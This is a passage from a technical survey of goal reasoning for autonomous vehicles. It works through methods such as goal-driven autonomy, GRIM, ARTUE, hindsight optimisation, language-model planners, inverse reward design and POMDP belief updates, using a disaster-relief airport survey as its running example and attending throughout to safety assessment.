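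When no event in its domain model explains an observation, a program called FoolMeTwice hypothesises a new kind of event and uses it from then on. This could fill some gaps in the model. For example, if the model predicts that people near a collapsed building move about, nothing in it would explain a crowd standing still. The program could learn that something makes crowds stop, but it would not learn from this that the drone's own noise was drowning out voices.

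**Goal formulation.** The program uses the discrepancy, its explanation and the current state to generate a goal, such as having the fallen bridge reported to the base. It can do this with rules, built-in motives or cost estimates. Many discrepancies need no new goal. In *Toward Problem Recognition, Explanation and Goal Formulation*, Kondrakunta, Gogineni and colleagues call any mismatch between expectation and observation an anomaly, and call an anomaly a problem only if it needs a response. Arriving ten minutes late is an anomaly, but it is a problem only if the delay would make the vehicle run out of battery or miss its deadline.

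**Goal management.** The program adds the new goal to the pending goals, may change or remove some of them, and chooses which to give the planner next. The airport survey can stay on the list while the vehicle reports the bridge. The planner then produces a new plan with new expectations, and the cycle repeats.

The other three steps do not run unless the program detects a discrepancy (Dannenhauer, Muñoz-Avila and Cox, 2020, *Expectations for agents with goal-driven autonomy*). So even a vehicle with excellent rules for choosing goals will keep pursuing a bad goal if nothing contradicts its expectations.

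Aha reports an experiment on how much detection can matter. His group's Tactical Battle Manager controls simulated combat aircraft, and the researchers replaced its components one at a time with simpler ones. The simplified discrepancy detector noticed only incoming missiles. With the full detector, which also checked for things such as low fuel and failed predictions, the program changed its goals about five times as often. In 200 trials against a version with every component simplified, the full program won 127 battles and lost 50. These are wins in simulated battles, so they are little evidence of safety. A safety case would also have to cover many more decisions for a program that changes its goals five times as often.

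Newer programs can set goals from camera images and instructions in ordinary language. *NavHarness* (2026) describes a program that sets one local goal at a time and specifies what visual evidence would show that the goal is complete. In one example, the program is following a route past a yellow chair when it encounters an unexpected stairway. It sets a corrective goal of returning to the corridor, then resumes the route. The original instruction limits what the corrective goal can be, and the program does not count the unfinished stage as complete.

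### The goal lifecycle

Goal-driven autonomy has no explicit way to represent the constraints on a goal, the tasks that would achieve it, or the suspension of a goal whose plan can no longer run. Aha says his group developed a fuller model, the goal lifecycle, for this reason. In the lifecycle, the program applies a "strategy" to move a goal from one stage to the next.

| Strategy | What the program does | Example from the airport survey |
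|---|---|---|
| Formulate | Creates a goal with its initial constraints | Survey the airport within nine hours |
| Select | Chooses a goal whose prerequisites and resources are in place | Take the airport before the offices |
| Expand | Generates possible plans, with expectations for each | Use one vehicle or two, at normal or high speed |
| Commit | Picks one plan | Use one vehicle at normal speed |
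| Dispatch | Starts the plan and sets the bounds for judging it | Send out the ground vehicle |
| Monitor | Compares progress with those bounds | Track how much of the search path is left |
| Evaluate | Determines how an event affects the goal | Find that rubble has slowed the survey |
| Resolve | Repairs the plan, plans again, or postpones or replaces the goal | Add the drone to the survey |

The program can also drop an unfinished goal at any stage. Resolving a problem usually sends the goal back to an earlier stage. For example, a postponed airport survey waits until the program selects it again.

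For each goal, the program keeps a record that Roberts and colleagues write as

N = ⟨C, X, x, o⟩.

C is the set of constraints, X is the set of possible plans, x is the plan the program has chosen, and o is the stage the goal has reached. X can also contain more than plans, such as a simple rule or a change of behaviour. The program keeps the constraints it received from an operator separate from those it added itself. This helps with safety because designers can let the program relax its own constraints, such as a preferred route, but forbid it from relaxing the operator's.

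Because the alternatives in X are recorded, the program does not have to plan from scratch when a plan fails. If one vehicle is too slow, the program can use the recorded plan for two vehicles, but it must check that the plan still suits the conditions.

Roberts and colleagues also propose a table, the goal memory, that records every goal's score on several criteria. One of these is inertia, a bias against changing a goal's stage once the program has committed resources to it. Suppose the airport scores 10 and the first office 9, and small changes in the battery estimate reverse the order every few minutes. Without inertia, the ground vehicle could keep driving back and forth between them. If the program requires a lead of 3 points before it switches, the vehicle finishes one survey before starting the other. Too much inertia would keep the vehicle at a site it should leave, so a goal such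 as returning with a low battery should be exempt from this bias.

The records are also useful after the mission. *Can you do this?* (2020) describes a goal manager for robots that marks each goal as pending, active, suspended, cancelled, satisfied or failed. When a goal ends, the manager keeps the tree of actions the robot carried out for it. An investigator asking why a drone left the airport could use such a record to find which goal replaced the survey and which action failed beforehand.

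*Goal Lifecycle Networks For Robotics* presents a later, formal version of the lifecycle and demonstrates it in proofs of concept with a two-armed robot that sorts items into baskets, a team of small drones that surveys a region, and a simulated disaster-relief operation.

### The airport survey in GRIM

Aha's group used the lifecycle to control the two vehicles in the airport scenario. Johnson and colleagues described the resulting program, Goal Reasoning with Information Measures (GRIM), in 2016. GRIM evaluates each survey by a single number, the remaining uncertainty, measured as the length of the search path the vehicles have yet to travel. Each survey goal has a limit on how much uncertainty may remain as time passes.

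For example, suppose the search path at the airport is 24 km long and the deadline is nine hours. GRIM commits to a plan in which the ground vehicle covers 4 km per hour, so the expected distance remaining after t hours is 24 − 4t km. It also sets a worst-case bound of 24 − 3t km, which corresponds to a speed of 3 km per hour.

For two hours everything goes as planned, and 16 km remain. Then the vehicle reaches an area full of rubble and slows to 2 km per hour. From that point the remaining path is

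16 − 2(t − 2) = 20 − 2t km.

This equals the worst-case bound when 20 − 2t = 24 − 3t, so t = 4. Four hours into the mission, with 12 km left, GRIM evaluates the goal. It would drop the goal as completed if the survey were complete, or as failed if the survey had already broken the goal's constraints. Neither is the case, so GRIM tries to resolve the problem.

At 2 km per hour the vehicle would finish at hour ten, an hour late. Widening the worst-case bound would stop the alarm but not fix the delay. GRIM could repair the plan by raising the speed to 3 km per hour, if the rubble allows it, and finish at hour eight. It could also expand the goal again and commit to a plan with both vehicles. If the drone adds 4 km per hour, they would finish the remaining 12 km in two hours, but the offices would have to wait. If GRIM leaves the plan as it is, it will have to mark the survey as failed at hour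 nine with only 2 km left. A designer might prefer a softer deadline for a survey that is more than 90 percent complete.

GRIM detected the problem two hours after it began. When the vehicle slowed to 2 km per hour, it had 16 km left and would have finished at hour ten. If GRIM had projected the new speed forward and called in the drone then, the vehicles could have finished after four hours and 40 minutes instead of six hours. Aha suggests this kind of extension, in which GRIM would adapt its expectations to the actual rate of progress and find problems sooner.

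A stricter bound would also give an earlier warning. With a bound of 24 − 3.8t km, GRIM would react about 13 minutes after the vehicle slowed down. But a vehicle that averaged 3.7 km per hour throughout would set off the alarm almost immediately, even though it would finish in six and a half hours.

The length of the remaining path can also be misleading. If dust covers the camera, GRIM's measure can still fall steadily to zero as the vehicle drives all 24 km on schedule, even though it brings back no usable pictures. Aha notes that tracking the area the sensors have covered would be more accurate.

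In an ablation study, Johnson and colleagues tested GRIM in simulated disasters with and without its strategies for resolving problems. Aha reports that the strategies improved GRIM's performance and let it complete more goals under uncertain and changing conditions, but he gives no figures for the size of the improvement. The number of goals completed also measures usefulness rather than safety, since a vehicle could complete more goals while taking more risks.

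### What the vehicle checks

Designers have to decide which expectations a vehicle will check, and how often. Checking everything takes time and power, and in a changing environment many of the differences from what the vehicle expected are irrelevant. Dannenhauer and colleagues compared several ways of deciding what to check and when, using two simulated environments. In one of them, Marsworld, a program has to activate enough beacons, fires and flares to make a signal, while wind and faults keep putting them out. The program can see its own square and the neighbouring ones without penalty, but is penalised for checking anything farther away.

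In 1,000 random scenarios, programs that checked only their next action's conditions, or only its conditions and effects, failed to achieve most of their goals. They stopped because their records listed enough beacons as active, but some of those beacons had gone out after the programs moved on. Programs that kept checking the results of all their earlier actions ("informed expectations") achieved every goal. Programs that checked every fact they had recorded ("eager expectations") also achieved every goal, but needed much more sensing.

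The airport survey has a complication that Marsworld lacks. Suppose the ground vehicle has crossed the bridge and is now surveying the runway. Checking the next action does not cover the bridge. Informed expectations also omit it, because they include only the effects of the vehicle's own actions, and the vehicle did not build the bridge. Eager expectations include the bridge, along with every other road and building on record.

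Another option, goal regression, works backwards from the goal through the rest of the plan and collects the conditions the plan still depends on. If the plan includes the drive home, one condition is that the bridge is standing. The list is the shortest that suffices, but it applies only to that plan, so the vehicle has to recompute it whenever the plan or goal changes. If the new plan ends at the airport, the list no longer includes the bridge. A designer who wants the vehicle always to have a way back should therefore make that a permanent condition, independent of the current plan.

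Checking less often can greatly reduce sensing. In a second experiment, Dannenhauer and colleagues had the programs verify their goal before stopping and continue if they had not achieved it. In Marsworld, a program that checked its informed expectations after every action used 9.6 percent of the maximum possible sensing on average. Checking after every fifth action reduced this to 3.2 percent, and the program still achieved all its goals. Checking after every twentieth action used 7.3 percent, because the program more often tried to stop before achieving its goal.

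In Marsworld, though, a late discovery only causes extra work, but a drone that checks for people below it after every fifth action may fly over somebody between checks. How often a vehicle should check a safety constraint depends on how quickly harm can happen, and it may need to check far more often than would be most efficient for completing the mission.

Expectations can also be too precise. An underwater vehicle never holds exactly the predicted speed, and a program that treated each small difference as a discrepancy would keep reconsidering its goals for no reason. PHOBOS, a planner from the Naval Research Laboratory, therefore predicts a range of acceptable values for quantities such as speed. Wider ranges produce fewer false alarms but let larger real errors go undetected.

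### Trials at sea

The laboratory tried goal-driven autonomy on a real vehicle in Chesapeake Bay, in work that Wilson, McMahon and colleagues (2018) describe as preliminary. According to Aha, the vehicle was a 19-kilogram Iver2, a small torpedo-shaped craft that ran the goal-reasoning program on a single-core onboard processor. Its goals were to reach a starting point, survey a region as if searching for mines, and return to its launch point.

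During the survey, the researchers simulated an unexpected surface vessel. In half of the runs in the water, the vessel made only engine noise. The program detected a discrepancy and attributed it to a vessel within range, but kept its goal. In the other half, the vessel also emitted sonar pings, a sign that it was hunting for the underwater vehicle. The program attributed the pings to a hostile vessel and set a high-priority goal of retreating to a safe point. When the pings stopped, it resumed the survey.

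The program chose the right response in all 25 simulated trials and all six trials in the water. This shows that it can run the full cycle on a small vehicle's computer and return to an interrupted goal. The results are weak evidence of reliability, because six successes in the water rule out only failure rates above about 39 percent at 95 percent confidence, by the same calculation as for the 20 clean exercises. The water was also calm, and the vehicle stayed within a metre of the surface. The intruder's sounds were simulated and reached the program already classified, so the trials did not test whether the vehicle could recognise a ping with its own sonar.

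The intruder was also a foreseen variation, in the sense used for the airport survey. It did not appear in the vehicle's plan, but the researchers had written a rule to retreat from sonar pings. The trials therefore tested whether the vehicle could detect a known kind of event and apply a known response, not what it would do in a situation that nobody had considered.

Wilson and Aha (2021), in *A Goal Reasoning Model for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles*, identify another weakness in the earlier program: it chose one goal at a time, without accurately estimating the resources each goal would use or assessing how the choice would affect the rest of the mission. A vehicle that diverted to inspect a ship might not have enough power left to finish its survey. Wilson and Aha built a new model that plans whole sequences of goals, and compared four ways of choosing the sequence with two simpler baselines.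 None of the four did better than the baselines on both reward and risk, although one took less risk than either baseline.

A more serious problem occurred when the laboratory tested goal-driven autonomy on an underwater vehicle. At one point, the low-level control software could not work out the vehicle's motion correctly. The vehicle strayed far from its intended path, and the software did not report this to the goal-reasoning program.

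Better rules for choosing goals would not have solved this problem on their own, because the program had no discrepancy to respond to. For example, a heading error of 5 degrees that goes undetected over 2 km would put the vehicle about 174 metres to one side of its path. If the navigation software still reports that the vehicle has reached its waypoint, the reported position matches the expected one, and the goal-reasoning program continues the survey in the wrong place.

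To catch such an error, the program must check an expectation against a source other than the faulty position estimate. An underwater vehicle could compare the measured depth of the seabed with a chart, or surface for a satellite fix. The survey drone could check whether the runway markings appear in its camera where the map puts them. These checks can also fail, because an earthquake can change a coastline and dust can cover runway markings, but they would give the program a chance to detect that the vehicle is lost.

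## Where the new goals come from

Once a vehicle has detected a discrepancy and found a likely cause, it needs a way to form a new goal. Its designers can write rules that name a goal for each kind of event, or give the vehicle general motives and let it score the possible goals. They can also have it compare whole sequences of tasks, or drop explicit goals and have it minimise a cost function. More recently, researchers have used language models to turn an operator's sentence into goals. A safety assessor needs to know what each method does in a situation nobody foresaw, and what they can inspect before the vehicle leaves.

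### Rules written in advance

ARTUE, short for Autonomous Response to Unexpected Events, uses hand-written rules to choose its goals. Molineaux, Klenk and Aha presented it in *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation* (2010) as the first program built on goal-driven autonomy. They tested it in the TAO Sandbox, a simulator used to train US Navy officers in anti-submarine warfare.

ARTUE controlled a ship in three scenarios. In Scouting, it identified nearby ships until a submarine attacked, which gave it the added goals of identifying and destroying the submarine. In Iceberg, it was carrying cargo when lightning struck an iceberg and a severe storm began, so it had to find shelter and rescue people from a sinking ship. In SubHunt, it had to find and destroy a submarine while sweeping the mines the submarine laid.

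Each of ARTUE's rules pairs a kind of situation with a goal and a fixed intensity, which determines the goal's priority. A similar rule for the ground vehicle might be "if an aftershock has brought down a bridge, report the bridge, intensity 7". If the airport survey has intensity 5, the vehicle reports the bridge first.

Molineaux and colleagues found that ARTUE performed well and that each of its components contributed. A follow-up paper, *Goal-Driven Autonomy for Responding to Unexpected Events in Strategy Simulations* (Klenk, Molineaux and Aha, 2012), compared ARTUE with a program that planned once before starting and with one that replanned after each discrepancy but kept its original goal. ARTUE did better than both in scenarios that required reasoning about unseen objects or offered opportunities outside the mission.

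ARTUE's plan did not account for the storm, but somebody had written a rule for storms. Powell, Molineaux and Aha (2011) acknowledge in *Active and Interactive Discovery of Goal Selection Knowledge* that ARTUE cannot respond to novel situations, meaning those for which nobody has encoded a goal. When no rule matches, the program generates no new goal and continues with its existing ones. For example, a survey drone with no rule for silent crowds would keep flying over people who had gone quiet to listen for survivors.

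Rules are easy to inspect one at a time. The assessor can read each one, try it on a list of situations and find out after a mission which rule produced which goal. Checking how the rules interact is much harder, since 40 rules make 780 pairs. For example, if "clear the road for an ambulance" has intensity 6 and reporting the bridge has intensity 7, the ground vehicle would finish its report while an ambulance waited behind it.

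Powell and colleagues tried to reduce the work of writing rules by having the program learn from an expert. Their version, T-ARTUE, stores cases that each pair a situation with the goal the expert chose for it. When something unexpected happens, T-ARTUE finds the most similar case and adopts its goal. The less similar the case, the more likely the program is to ask the expert instead.

T-ARTUE reached 90 percent of ARTUE's performance after five training runs in SubHunt and 15 in Iceberg. The "expert" was another program, which answered every query and corrected every mistake after each run. Without any corrections, T-ARTUE could fail catastrophically, because it could not use queries to undo a wrong early assumption.

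T-ARTUE can also choose the right goal for the wrong reason. Each stored situation contained 40 to 70 facts, of which usually only one to five mattered. In an example from Powell and colleagues, the program decides to seek shelter partly because of the storm and partly because of a helicopter's location. An assessor could find this error in the stored weights before a change in the helicopter's location could lead the program to choose the wrong goal.

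Asking for help in unfamiliar situations is a limited safeguard because T-ARTUE can compare only the facts it represents. If the drone's model has no term for sound, a crowd listening for survivors may look the same as a crowd waiting for a bus, which the drone has seen before. The program is then unlikely to ask for help, and with the radio down it would get no reply if it did.

Another way to extend existing knowledge is to give the vehicle an ontology, a formal description of the kinds of things in a domain and how they relate. A ship with no rule for a drifting container might then treat it as a floating obstacle and steer around it. Ghanadbashi (2024), in *Ontology-Enhanced Decision-Making for Autonomous Agents in Dynamic and Partially Observable Environments*, used ontologies to help programs generate goals in unforeseen situations, and improved on several standard learning methods.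 The tests covered traffic signals, computer networks, factory scheduling and heating, but no vehicles. An ontology is as readable as a set of rules, but it helps only if the new thing belongs to a kind the ontology already includes and the usual response to that kind is right. Steering around the container would not be enough, for example, if it were leaking chemicals.

### General motives

M-ARTUE, a version from 2013, replaces ARTUE's goal rules with three motives. The social motive favours goals that operators or teammates have assigned. The opportunity motive favours saving resources and keeping many actions available, and the exploration motive favours states that the vehicle has not visited. For each possible goal g, the program makes a plan, predicts the sequence of states X_g that the plan would lead through, and calculates

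score(g) = Σₘ uₘ(s) · fₘ(X_g).

Here fₘ is the plan's fitness, or how well it serves motive m, and uₘ is the urgency of that motive in the current state s. The program chooses the goal with the highest score. Social urgency grows as long as the vehicle achieves none of the operator's goals. Opportunity urgency grows as the vehicle uses up resources and has fewer actions available. Exploration urgency starts high and falls over time.

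The researchers tested M-ARTUE in a simulation in which it had to move as many as three Mars rovers past hazards to their destinations within a fixed number of actions. Nobody had written goal rules for M-ARTUE, yet it performed about as well as ARTUE at three levels of difficulty. Not having to write those rules saves designers a lot of work. But a rover can explore Mars without endangering anyone, so the test has little bearing on vehicles in a populated town.

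Because exploration urgency starts high, it can outweigh the operator's goal early in a mission. Suppose the ground vehicle can either survey the airport or explore an unmapped district, and the plans have these (invented) fitness values:

| Goal | Social | Opportunity | Exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey the airport | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Explore the district | 0 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

Suppose the urgencies start at 0.2 for the social motive, 0.1 for opportunity and 0.9 for exploration. The airport scores 0.20 + 0.04 + 0.27 = 0.51 and the district scores 0.04 + 0.81 = 0.85, so the vehicle sets off to explore the district. An hour later, the urgencies might be 0.8, 0.3 and 0.4. The airport now scores 1.04 and the district 0.48, so the vehicle turns back towards the airport, having used an hour's worth of battery charge.

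Even with no malfunction, the vehicle in this example explores whenever exploration urgency is more than 1/0.6 (about 1.67) times social urgency. An assessor can calculate such switching points from the formula and ask the operator whether they are acceptable. The operator might want exploration to count only when no assigned goal is achievable.

The program scores every goal against its motives, so the vehicle always has something to pursue, even in a situation that no rule covers, but the goal may be a bad one. None of the three motives concerns people nearby, so an unvisited building would score well on exploration even with a silent crowd beside it. Adding a fourth motive for avoiding harm would not solve this, because the other three could still outweigh it. The program would have to remove any goal whose plan breaks a safety constraint before scoring the rest.

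Designers also have to decide where to put the motives. Coddington's *Motivations for MADbot* describes another robot architecture that generates goals from motives, and compares keeping the motives in a separate model with building them into the planner's domain model. A separate model would be easier for an assessor to find and check. Wilson and Aha later left out the motive to explore. Their underwater vehicles explore only when a task such as a seabed survey rewards it, so the place is set and the resources needed are estimated before exploration begins.

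### Choosing a whole sequence of goals

M-ARTUE picks one goal at a time, which can waste mission time. Suppose the airport survey is worth 10 points and takes five hours, while the two offices are worth 6 and 5 points and take three hours each. With seven hours of battery, a vehicle that starts with the most valuable site earns 10 points and has too little time left for either office. A vehicle that compares whole sequences of goals would survey both offices in six hours and earn 11 points.

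Wilson and Aha's model makes this kind of comparison. From the set of available tasks, it looks for a subset T′, and an order for it, that maximise

Σ r(T), subject to Σ cᵢ(T) < Bᵢ for every i,

where both sums run over the tasks in T′. The reward for task T is r(T), its cost of type i is cᵢ(T), including the journey to it, and Bᵢ is the budget for that type of cost. There are two budgets here, one for time and one for risk. The answer depends heavily on the rewards. In the airport example, a difference of one point made the vehicle skip the airport, which the relief authority may have cared about most.

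In Wilson and Aha's simulation, two underwater vehicles searched three areas of Boston Harbor for mine-like objects while two surface vessels moved through. An underwater vehicle accumulated risk points whenever a surface vessel came within 150 metres, at a rate that rose linearly to 100 points per second at zero distance. The risk budget was 1,000 points. At 75 metres, where the rate is 50 points per second, a vehicle would use up the budget in 20 seconds.

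A baseline that never changed its plan earned the most reward but exceeded the risk budget. Of the four goal-reasoning methods, only GRASP stayed within the budget on average. GRASP builds a plan by adding tasks in random order, each in its best position, and then looks for swaps that improve the plan. It earned the second-lowest reward of all the programs. Wilson and Aha suspect that changes in the harbour often made its plans invalid before it could complete them.

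GRASP's average comes from only five trials, and a program that meets a risk budget on average can still exceed it on a particular mission. Conditions in the trials were also easier than in a real harbour, because the vehicles could always locate the surface vessels and communicate with each other. A risk budget of this kind is useful for choosing between plans, but it is not a substitute for a safety constraint.

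In an unforeseen situation, the vehicles could combine their tasks in new ways. For example, they could loiter without reward until a ship had passed, or surface to send a message. They could not perform a kind of task that was not in their library, so an assessor can read every task they might choose, along with its reward and costs. The order of the tasks is harder to predict, because the program searches partly at random and has ten seconds to find a plan. Recording the random seed would help investigators replay the program's choices.

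Uncrewed aircraft in service do much less of this. Nagarajan, Dauer and Holzapfel (2026), in *Challenges and Opportunities in UAS Mission and Contingency Management*, reviewed existing methods and found that drones typically rely on predefined procedures for foreseeable problems such as a lost link or low fuel. These procedures do not weigh one mission goal against another. Research on planning for a single aircraft generally assumes that every task must be done unless something prevents it, so it gives little guidance on which task to drop.

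Nagarajan and colleagues explain why a drone's ability to change its goals matters in disaster relief. A drone delivering parts to an offshore wind farm can deliberately crash into the sea as a last resort. Over a disaster area, nobody knows of a safe place to crash, and relief workers may need the drone for the next delivery. The drone may also find people standing where it was going to drop its cargo, and must then decide whether to wait, go to another site first or abandon that delivery.

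One proposal is to rank plans by mission success and by the aircraft's chance of survival. If two plans achieve every goal but only one keeps an alternative landing site within reach, that one ranks higher. But the aircraft's survival is a poor measure of people's safety. After an earthquake, the best landing site for the aircraft may be a park where residents are camping. Nagarajan and colleagues treat risk to people on the ground as a separate requirement. They also want flight tests to detect unexpected behaviour when designers add goal decisions to the aircraft's other functions.

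### Planning without a separate goal component

Paredes and Ruml argued in *Goal Reasoning as Multilevel Planning* (2017) that vehicles do not need a special component for choosing goals, and McKenney and Ruml extended the argument in *Goal-driven Autonomy Without GDA* (2023). In their approach, the designer assigns a penalty to each undesirable event, and a planner looks for actions that keep the total penalty low. If the bridge to the airport falls, the vehicle needs no rule about changing goals to go to an office instead, because doing so now carries a lower penalty.

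Their planner uses a method called hindsight optimisation. It samples N possible worlds that fit what the vehicle has observed. For each action a that the vehicle could take now, it calculates

Q(a) = (1/N) Σᵢ [c(sᵢ, a) + V(sᵢ′)].

In sampled world i, sᵢ is the current state, c(sᵢ, a) is the cost of action a, and sᵢ′ is the next state. V is the lowest cost the vehicle could achieve over a limited number of further steps if it had complete information about that world. The vehicle takes the action with the lowest Q, observes what happens and repeats the calculation.

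McKenney and Ruml tested this in a simulation where a navy ship protects four cargo ships from one to three hidden submarines on a seven-by-seven grid. The penalty was 1 point for moving, 20 for damage to a cargo ship, 80 for losing a cargo ship and 40 for losing the navy ship. They ran each program three times in 200 random worlds, with 30 steps per run. The hindsight planner sampled 30 possible worlds at each step and planned five steps ahead in each.

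The hindsight planner's ship had a lower average cost than ships that stood still, moved at random or patrolled a fixed rectangle. It also did better than a ship that patrolled until a nearby cargo ship was attacked and then went to protect it, and better than a ship controlled by a version of the planner that never learned from observations. Only a planner that could see every submarine achieved a lower cost. The hindsight planner had no goal of patrolling, but its ship patrolled because this reduced the expected cost.

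McKenney and Ruml conclude that their method works just as well as goal-driven autonomy, but they did not test it against ARTUE. Their simple patrols only resembled programs that ARTUE had outperformed in a different simulator. The grid was also simpler than the TAO Sandbox, and the ship had unlimited time to consider each move. The experiment supports the narrower claim that some behaviour credited to goal reasoning can come from a planner alone.

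Molineaux and colleagues found that ARTUE performed worse without its goal-reasoning component. McKenney and Ruml have a good reply, which is that this shows only that ARTUE's design depends on the component, not that other designs need it, just as some engines need a carburettor but fuel-injected ones do not. They also argue that only a planner can properly estimate how bad each outcome would be in the current situation, which a fixed intensity ignores. Wilson and Aha replaced their own earlier model for a similar reason.

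However, someone still has to write the costs and the model that generates the sampled worlds. In the 2017 tests, the planner had an exact model of how the enemy would move. The 2023 tests were more demanding because the ship's model of the submarines was slightly wrong. In both, the planner had a term for every kind of danger it faced. If the model leaves out a hazard, such as a burst water main, the planner won't find it no matter how many worlds it samples.

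Even a danger that the model includes may be missing from a small sample. If there is a 1 percent chance that somebody will walk out from behind a wall below the drone, the chance that none of 30 sampled worlds includes this is 0.99³⁰, or about 74 percent, so 30 samples are too few. With 300 samples the chance falls to about 5 percent, but the planner has to do ten times as much computation.

Hindsight optimisation can also undervalue looking for information. Suppose the local official is equally likely to be in either of two offices. From a junction, each office is 10 minutes away, and driving from one to the other takes 30 minutes. A vehicle that guesses will take 10 minutes if it is right and 40 if it is wrong, an average of 25. A vehicle that first spends 5 minutes raising its camera to see which office is occupied will take 15 in total.

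However, the planner assumes that the vehicle will know which world it is in after its next action. Waiting for one minute therefore appears to take only 1 + 10 = 11 minutes, less than raising the camera. But the vehicle learns nothing by waiting, so after a minute the same calculation favors waiting again. Paredes and Ruml acknowledge that the method may miss the best action even with unlimited samples. McKenney and Ruml offer it as only one possible planner, and planners that account for what the vehicle will learn avoid this mistake.

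Each approach has an advantage for inspection. A cost table is short, and an assessor can rerun the planner on it. But the program's log would contain only the average cost of each action, and an investigator would have to infer from those costs that the drone had given up on the airport. With explicit goals, the log can record that the vehicle replaced its survey goal and which discrepancy led to the change.

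Penalties also let the planner trade safety for time. If the penalty is 1,000 points for hitting a person and 1 point for each minute of delay, the planner will accept a 1 percent chance of hitting somebody to save 11 minutes. Raising the penalty for hitting a person to a million points makes this less likely, but the planner would still accept a small enough risk to avoid a long enough delay.

Experience at sea does not settle the dispute either. *The Rational Selection of Goal Operations and the Integration of Search Strategies* (2022) comes from researchers who also work with underwater vehicles but had not yet used goal-driven autonomy in field trials. The Naval Research Laboratory did use it in Chesapeake Bay, but did not compare it with a planner like Ruml's.

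### Goals from an operator's sentence

Rules, motives and costs all require someone to translate the mission into a formal language. A language model can start from a sentence such as "Find out whether relief planes can land at the airport" and infer that the vehicle should look for cracks and debris on the runway. *SPINE* (Ravichandran, Murali and colleagues, 2025) presents a planner for incomplete instructions like this one.

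In SPINE, a language-model planner, the vehicle builds a map of places and labelled objects as it travels. A language model uses the instruction and the map to propose a few tasks, such as exploring a region or inspecting an object. Other software checks the tasks before the vehicle acts on them, and the model plans again as the map grows. In simulation and in real outdoor areas of more than 20,000 square metres, SPINE was over twice as efficient in time and distance as earlier language-model planners.

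The same group reported several kilometres of missions in *Deploying Foundation Model-Enabled Air and Ground Robots in the Field* (2025), and early work on a drone that ran a small language model on board. Running the model on board matters for the airport survey because a vehicle that depends on a remote model loses its planner when it loses radio contact. But distance and time measure usefulness, and a relief authority can't learn from either result how often the planner would choose a dangerous goal.

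Language models have an advantage in situations that designers did not foresee. After the 2017 earthquake in Mexico City, rescuers raised their fists to ask for silence. The designers may not have included that gesture in the drone's domain model, but a language model may well have learned about it from news reports. If the camera software reports a crowd with raised fists, the model could propose moving away. It could equally propose flying closer to see what the crowd wants, and there is no rule that people can read to find out which it will propose.

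The assessor can read the goals that the model writes down, and can test the model before the mission on randomly chosen combinations of instruction and scene. The limits on clean test records apply here too, and a newer language model would need a new set of tests.

The model also needs an independent way to check its progress. A compiler and tests can expose errors in software a language model writes, but when the model directs a vehicle, it may have only its own judgement that the runway survey is complete. NavHarness partly addresses this by specifying in advance what visual evidence would show that a goal is complete. Measuring the area photographed would be a stronger check because it does not depend on the model's interpretation of the pictures.

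### The stated objective as evidence

Every method described so far takes somebody's rules, cost functions or instructions at face value, though whoever wrote them may have had only ordinary conditions in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should treat its stated objective as evidence of what the designer wanted. In the paper's example, a designer writes an objective for a robot that must reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. The designer doesn't think about lava and tests the objective on terrain without any, but the robot then has to work where there is lava.

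A robot that takes the objective literally sees no reason to avoid lava. Inverse reward design instead calculates how probable each possible true objective w* is, given the stated objective w̃ and the environment M̃ that the designer had in mind:

P(w* | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w̃ | w*, M̃) · P(w*).

The first factor on the right is large if w̃ would produce good behaviour in M̃ by the standard of w*. The method therefore assumes that designers tend to write objectives that work well in the conditions they considered. Since M̃ contains no lava, an objective that penalises lava and one that ignores it produce the same behaviour there. The robot remains uncertain whether lava should be penalised, and can choose the route with the best worst case.

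Suppose a designer has tuned the ground vehicle's objective on an exercise ground, where the vehicle loses 1 point per minute. In the town, a 10-minute shortcut crosses 5 metres of grey sludge that never appeared in the exercises, and the road around it takes 16 minutes. If the vehicle takes the objective literally, sludge has a value of zero, so the shortcut scores −10, the road scores −16, and the vehicle drives into the sludge. But if the true value could be +1, 0 or −4 points per metre, the shortcut could score −5, −10 or −30 respectively. The road scores −16 in every case, so a vehicle that plans for the worst case takes the road.

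Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in small simulated grids, where it led the robot to avoid lava that the designer had not considered. In a disaster, the same caution could stop a mission. If every route out of the base crosses unfamiliar ground, the worst case of leaving may always be worse than that of staying. The method also needs sensors and a model that can distinguish new things from familiar ones. It would make the vehicle cautious about sludge but would not help a drone that has no term for sound.

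Later work has used the idea to improve objectives before a mission. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) describes a method in which designers write a separate objective for each environment and a common objective is inferred from them. In user studies, this was faster and easier than writing one objective for all the environments at once, and gave better results. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) describes a program that proposes environments where the current objective might produce bad behaviour, so that the designer can correct the objective during development. In a simplified driving task, this improved the car's behaviour in new environments more quickly. For the airport survey, the method would also give the assessor a list of the situations the designer had considered.

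## Acting on incomplete observation

Whichever method a vehicle uses to choose its goals, it has to work from sensor readings that may be wrong or incomplete. A rule such as "if an aftershock has brought down a bridge, report it" does not help a ground vehicle that cannot tell whether the bridge is down. The vehicle has to weigh each possibility by its likelihood.

The usual mathematical model for this is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, define it by a set of states, a set of actions, a set of observations, a reward for each action in each state, and three kinds of probability:

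- b₀(s), the probability that the vehicle starts in state s
- T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′
- Z(o | s), the probability that the sensors report o when the true state is s

Aha's domain model gave the set of states that could follow an action. A POMDP assigns a probability to each of these states and adds a model of the sensors.

Since the vehicle cannot see the true state, it keeps a belief b, which assigns a probability to every state in the model. After taking action a and receiving report o, it calculates a new belief:

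b′(s′) = Z(o | s′) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / N.

The sum is the predicted probability of each state after the action. Z then gives more weight to states in which the report is likely. Dividing by N, the total of these weighted values over all states, makes the new probabilities add up to 1. N is also the model's probability of the report before it arrived.

### One bridge and two reports

Suppose the bridge on the way to the airport is either intact or damaged, and the vehicle starts with a probability of 0.9 that it is intact. The camera software reports "intact" with probability 0.95 if the bridge is intact and 0.2 if it is damaged. Looking at the bridge does not change it, so after one report of "intact" the chance of damage is

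(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.95) = 0.02 / 0.875 ≈ 2.3%.

After two independent reports of "intact", it is

(0.1 × 0.2²) / (0.1 × 0.2² + 0.9 × 0.95²) ≈ 0.5%.

If the relief authority lets the vehicle cross only when the chance of damage is below 1 percent, the vehicle must wait after one report and may cross after two.

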